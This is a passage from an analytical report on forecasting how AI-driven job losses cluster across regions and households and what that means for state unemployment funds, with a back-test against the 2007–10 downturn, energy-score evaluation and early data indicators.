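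Weak state unemployment funds also stop legislators from improving benefits, according to research by Hertel-Fernandez cited in Niskanen Center's *Back to the Base-ics*. The paper reports that most states don't raise enough revenue to prepare for a recession. Raising the share of unemployed people on benefits from 24% to 36% would increase costs by about half in good years and bad, so states would need higher taxes before the next recession as well as larger reserves.

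### How much AI could add to tax receipts

AI could also raise tax receipts, perhaps by far more than it adds to benefit costs. Suppose each of the example state's 5 million workers produces $150,000 a year, and AI raises output by 15% over ten years, in line with the Goldman Sachs estimate for productivity. If the gain builds evenly, it adds about $620 billion of output over the decade. If state and local governments collect 6% of that, they gain $37 billion, six times the extra benefit costs in a 99th-percentile year.

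Some of the most exposed places could gain the most, much as Silicon Valley prospered during the China shock. The San Francisco Bay Area has many exposed workers, but also many of the firms that sell AI and many of the people who own shares in them. Profits, share sales and rising house prices could bring in more tax than the displaced workers had paid. Brookings' *How new governors and legislators can ready their states* encourages states to pursue such gains by investing in skills, AI adoption by local industry, and infrastructure.

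The extra tax revenue would probably arrive too late for a sudden surge in job losses. In the first year of the example, output rises by 1.5%, which brings in about $675 million, but a 99th-percentile year costs $5.9 billion more in benefits than an average one. Displaced workers can claim benefits within weeks, while firms may spend heavily on AI for years before it raises their profits. Shareholders also generally pay tax on gains only when they sell.

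The tax revenue may also go to a different government. A company's shareholders can live in any state or abroad, and some states have no income tax. A state's benefit fund would automatically receive almost none of the money, because employers pay into the fund according to wages, not profits. California could collect a lot of tax from AI firms and still owe $21 billion for its benefit fund, unless its legislature chose to use that money to repay the debt. If the example state and its local governments collected only 1% of the extra output, they would gain about $6 billion over the decade, roughly the extra cost of one very bad year.

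Bayraktar (2026), in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets*, models how strongly automation's effect on household spending depends on who owns the gains. Spending ends up lower than it would without automation when ownership is concentrated, low-skilled workers are highly exposed, and automation makes existing equipment obsolete. It ends up higher with broader ownership, stronger productivity growth and less obsolescence. A comparison with US data puts the current economy near the boundary between the two cases.

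In the model, sales tax receipts could rise or fall, since they depend on household spending. But the model compares economies that have finished adjusting, so it can't show how long the gains would take. There also appears to be no published estimate of how much AI has added to tax receipts so far.

The risk to a budget depends mainly on whether the extra tax revenue arrives in the same years as the job losses. If AI works better than expected and firms adopt it quickly, layoffs and profits could surge together, and tax on the profits would partly offset the cost of the layoffs. If a recession or a collapse in share prices sets off the layoffs, profits and capital gains would fall as benefit claims rose. The Citrini scenario combines mass unemployment with a falling stock market.

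In the example state, benefit costs have a standard deviation of about $1.75 billion a year. Suppose tax receipts from AI have a standard deviation of $1 billion. If receipts tend to be high when costs are high (a correlation of 0.5), the standard deviation of the net cost is about $1.5 billion. It is about $2 billion if the two are uncorrelated, and about $2.4 billion if receipts tend to be low when costs are high (a correlation of −0.5). The receipts improve the average budget in all three cases, but they make the budget steadier only in the first.

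A forecaster can link tax receipts to the same national factor that drives job losses, then run the simulation twice, once with receipts rising as job losses rise and once with receipts falling. Subtracting expected AI tax receipts from expected benefit costs would hide the years in which a state must pay benefits before the receipts arrive.

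## Checking the forecast against past and incoming data

A simulation can produce precise ranges even when its correlations are badly chosen. Before relying on a simulation, a reviewer can apply the same method to an earlier downturn and count how often actual job losses fell outside the ranges it produces. Incoming data on layoffs and unemployment claims can show whether job losses are clustering more than the forecast assumed.

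### Running the forecast on a past downturn

1. Choose a past downturn and a cut-off date before it began. Estimate the model's correlations only from data published by that date. ALFRED, an archive run by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, keeps superseded versions of official figures. ALFRED's *Nevada* page, for example, has every version of the state's monthly unemployment rate since June 2007.
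2. Simulate the downturn many times and keep the runs in which the national rate is close to what actually happened. This separates the test of the regional spread from the test of the national forecast.
3. For each region, find the range that contains the middle 95% of those runs.
4. Count the regions whose actual result was outside their range. If the model is right, two or three of the 50 states and the District of Columbia should be outside on average.
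5. Treat each simulated run as if it were the real result and count its misses too. States that share a shock tend to miss together, so the count can be high by chance even when the model is right.

The national forecast needs its own check, and each downturn provides only one observation for it.

### State unemployment in 2010

In 2010, the US unemployment rate was 9.6%, and Nevada had a labour force of 1.386 million. If each of those people had independently had a 9.6% chance of being unemployed, the standard deviation of Nevada's rate would have been

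√(0.096 × 0.904 / 1,386,000) = 0.00025,

or about 0.025 percentage points. The state's actual rate, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, was 13.7%. That is 4.1 points above the national rate, or more than 160 standard deviations.

Part of a gap like this can come from lasting differences between states, which a forecaster could have known in advance. The rise since 2007, the last year before the downturn, is therefore a fairer test.

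| Unemployment rate | 2007 | 2010 | Rise (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 4.6% | 9.6% | 5.0 |
| Nevada | 4.8% | 13.7% | 8.9 |
| California | 5.4% | 12.4% | 7.0 |
| Michigan | 7.2% | 12.7% | 5.5 |
| North Dakota | 3.2% | 3.8% | 0.6 |

Michigan's unemployment rate was already 2.6 points above the national rate in 2007, which accounts for most of its gap in 2010. Nevada's was only 0.2 points above in 2007, so almost all of its 2010 gap developed after that. Across the 50 states and the District of Columbia, the standard deviation was 2.0 points for the 2010 rates and 1.6 points for the increases from 2007 to 2010.

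If workers lost their jobs independently and every state faced the national rise of 5.0 points, nearly every state's unemployment rate should have risen by 4.9 to 5.1 points. Only Tennessee's and Colorado's did. This comparison is too strict, because state unemployment rates are survey estimates. In 2011, the margin of error for Nevada's rate was about 0.75 points either way. But even with an allowance of a full point either side of the national rise, 26 of the 51 rises fall outside the range.

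A model with a separate risk for each industry would have predicted some of the remaining spread without any correlation between job losses, because construction workers were at high risk everywhere and some states had more of them.

The data also change after publication. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Regional and State Unemployment* (2011) first put Nevada's 2010 unemployment rate at 14.9%, 1.2 points above the later figure. A reviewer should fit the model to the figures available at the time of the forecast but judge it against the revised ones.

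### Which past recession to use

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' long-run file, *States and selected areas*, provides the data to test a simple forecast. The table covers the first six states in alphabetical order, Alabama to Colorado. Each 95% range is centered on the average rise in unemployment in 2007–10, and its width comes from the standard deviation of the six states' rises in one earlier downturn.

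| Downturn | Average rise (points) | Standard deviation of the rises (points) | States outside the resulting range in 2007–10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1979–82 | 3.7 | 1.9 | 0 of 6 |
| 1989–92 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 0 of 6 |
| 2000–03 | 1.9 | 0.7 | 4 of 6 |
| 2007–10 | 4.9 | 2.2 | – |

A forecaster relying on the most recent recession would have expected a third of the spread that occurred. Six states are too few to show which downturn is the best guide, but a reviewer can repeat the test with every state.

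The test can also show that a range is too wide. In the combined model, the regional share of 0.02 implies a standard deviation of about 2.5 points between regions when the national rate is 9.6%. The actual standard deviation between states was 2.0 points for the 2010 rates and 1.6 points for the rises since 2007. Some of that difference is reasonable, because the share is meant for commuting zones and a state averages over several of them. The 2010 figures therefore give no reason to raise the share.

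A good result for 2010 doesn't show that the model is right about AI. The housing crash hit some states far harder than others, while AI exposure is spread more evenly. Unemployment depends on hiring and on how many people stop looking for work, as well as on displacement.

### Scoring the joint forecast

Counting a forecast's misses ignores how large they were. A score measures how far the forecast was from the result, but scoring each region separately can't show whether the forecast missed a correlation between regions.

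The energy score can, because it judges all the regions at once. It treats each simulated run as a point, with one coordinate for each region's job losses:

energy score = average distance from a run to the actual result − ½ × average distance between two runs.

Lower scores are better. The second term gives credit for the spread of the forecast. Without it, a forecaster could get the best score by hiding uncertainty and predicting a single central value.

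Suppose two regions always lose the same share of their jobs, with a 50% chance that it is 2% and a 50% chance that it is 8%. One forecast correctly links the regions, and the other treats them as independent. This year both lose 8%.

The two forecasts get the same score when each region is scored separately. In both, half the runs for a region match the result and half miss it by 6 points, so the average distance from the result is 3 points. The average distance between two runs is also 3 points. The score is the first average minus half the second, or 3 − 1.5 = 1.5.

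Scored together, they differ:

- **Linked forecast.** Half the runs match the result. In the other half, both regions lose 2%, which is √(6² + 6²), or 8.49, away. The average distance is 4.24, both to the result and between runs, so the score is 2.12.
- **Independent forecast.** The four combinations are equally likely, at distances of 0, 6, 6 and 8.49. The average distance is 5.12, both to the result and between runs, so the score is 2.56.

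The gap narrows quickly as the correlation weakens. If the regions have the same result in only four years out of five, and the linked forecast allows for that, its average score is 2.40, while the independent forecast still scores 2.56. The independent forecast scores better in the years when the regions' results differ. Over four downturns, it would have the better overall score nearly one time in five, even though it wrongly treats the regions as independent.

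Statisticians disagree about how much it matters that the energy score changes little when a forecast gets correlations wrong. *Evaluating the Discrimination Ability of Proper Multivariate Scoring Rules* (2021) notes that mistaking a perfect correlation for none changes the score by only 7%. For two normally distributed outcomes, mistaking a correlation of 0.5 for zero changes it by less than 1%. *Multivariate Forecasting Evaluation* (2019) reproduces the pattern but argues that the percentage change is a poor measure of whether a score can tell a good forecast from a bad one, because a small difference is enough if it appears consistently.

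That defence works better for weather forecasters, who get a new result every day, than for people forecasting recessions. Before relying on the energy score, a reviewer can simulate four downturns from the model many times and count how often the model scores better than a forecast that assumes independent job losses. If it does so only slightly more than half the time, the score can't reliably distinguish the two forecasts.

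### Data that could show clustering early

Past downturns can't show whether AI job losses are clustering now. Several regular data sources can, but the quickest ones cover the fewest people.

| Source | What it shows | Delay | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layoff notices | Employer, place and number of jobs | Usually ahead of the layoffs | Small employers, small cuts, jobs left unfilled |
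| Weekly unemployment claims by state | New claims | About a week | People who don't claim; usually the employer and occupation |
| Monthly state unemployment rates | People without work who are looking for it | About a month | People who stop looking or move away |
| Gross job losses by state | Jobs lost at workplaces that shrink or close | About seven months | Whether workers were laid off or left by choice |
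| Surveys of whole households | Both partners' work | Weeks to publish, years to build up enough cases | Most couples, because the samples are small |
| Linked tax or payroll records | Both partners' earnings and employers | Often years | The reason for a job loss |

Federal law generally requires US employers with at least 100 staff to give 60 days' notice of a large layoff, and states publish the notices. These notices are the best early sign that a few employers are causing a region's losses. But a layoff of fewer than 500 people usually counts only if it removes at least a third of the staff at one site. A company could cut 300 of 1,000 jobs at an office without having to file a federal notice, although some states have stricter rules.

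Weekly unemployment claims show whether many states are losing jobs at once. In a state that averages 10,000 new claims a week, the count would typically vary by only about 100 if claims were independent. Actual counts vary far more, even in ordinary times, because of holidays, weather and factory shutdowns, so an analyst should compare each week with the same weeks in earlier years. The national figures don't include claimants' occupations, but California's tracker does.

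The unemployment rate can fall while employment is falling. Bureau of Labor Statistics figures show that Nevada's employment fell by about 14,000 between May and October 2026, but its unemployment rate fell from 5.2% to 4.7% because the labour force shrank by about 25,000. The figures don't show whether those people had stopped looking for work or left the state.

Some series also smooth out sudden changes. FRED's *Unemployment Level for Nevada* (2026) is a four-quarter average, so a jump lasting one quarter appears at one-fourth of its size. Recent values leave out October 2025, when a government shutdown stopped the survey.

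Gross job losses track displacement more closely than net job change does, but they are published late. On November 5, 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) reported that private workplaces in Nevada had lost 79,639 jobs in the first quarter and gained 80,460. A forecaster who saw only the net gain of 821 would have missed nearly all of these losses and gains.

Data on couples will take the longest to become useful. A survey of 15,000 two-earner couples would probably find fewer than one couple a month in which both partners were displaced that month. Clustering by employer or state will almost certainly show up first, and a forecaster will have to use the model to infer what that clustering means for couples.

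The payroll evidence on AI is strongest for reduced hiring of young people, which none of the first three sources would show. A graduate who never gets a first job doesn't appear in layoff notices and usually can't claim benefits. Meng and Chen cite one study that found slower hiring of young workers across industries and another that found slower hiring of junior staff within firms. Detecting such a slowdown early requires counts of new hires by age and occupation. Even if those counts show one, AI may not be the cause, because Meng and Chen report similar relative declines around the 2001 and 2008–09 recessions.

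Published AI hiring indices don't fill the gap. *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (Bertamini, Arsenio and colleagues, 2026) examines an OECD.AI index that compares hiring growth for people with AI skills to overall hiring growth. The index rises if firms hire more AI specialists or if they hire fewer people overall, and OECD.AI doesn't publish the separate counts. Across 24 European countries, a higher index went with slower employment growth, but two or three countries accounted for most of that result. As with the commuting zones in the China shock, the number of independent observations was much smaller than the number of places.

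### Common errors and their direction

Most errors in handling correlation make the worst outcomes look too mild, but some make them look too severe. The examples for the last three rows assume each worker has a 5% risk of displacement.

| Error | Effect on the forecast | Example |
|---|---|---|
| National range narrower than past recessions | Worst years too mild | A worst case in which unemployment rises 2 points, when it rose 5.0 between 2007 and 2010 |
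| Regional map with no uncertainty | Worst local outcomes too mild | A map of 2007 rates puts Nevada 0.2 points above the national rate; by 2010 it was 4.1 above |
| Household results built from individual averages | Too few couples losing both jobs, too many losing one | 0.25% of couples losing both jobs instead of 0.44% when partners work for different employers |
| Event correlation entered as a latent correlation | Worst years too mild | Entering 0.026 instead of 0.10 lowers the 99th percentile of job losses from 16.9% to 9.9% |
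| Same shock counted at two levels | Worst years too severe | Counting plant closures in the regional share as well, so that it is 0.04 instead of 0.02, raises a town's 99th percentile from 16.9% to 18.6% |

The third error can make estimates of hardship too high or too low, depending on how many couples can live on one wage. The fourth error can also be made in reverse, by entering a latent correlation of 0.10 as an event correlation. This gives a 0.73% chance that two workers both lose their jobs, about twice the correct 0.37%.

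A forecaster can also overestimate the regional share by treating survey error in published state rates as real variation, especially for small states, where the samples are smallest.

Errors in opposite directions can cancel out in the national total and still distort the rest of the forecast. For example, counting closures twice could offset a national range that is too narrow. The 99th percentile for the country would then look believable, but the forecast would exaggerate the risk in towns with one large employer. A reviewer therefore has to check the national, regional and household results separately.
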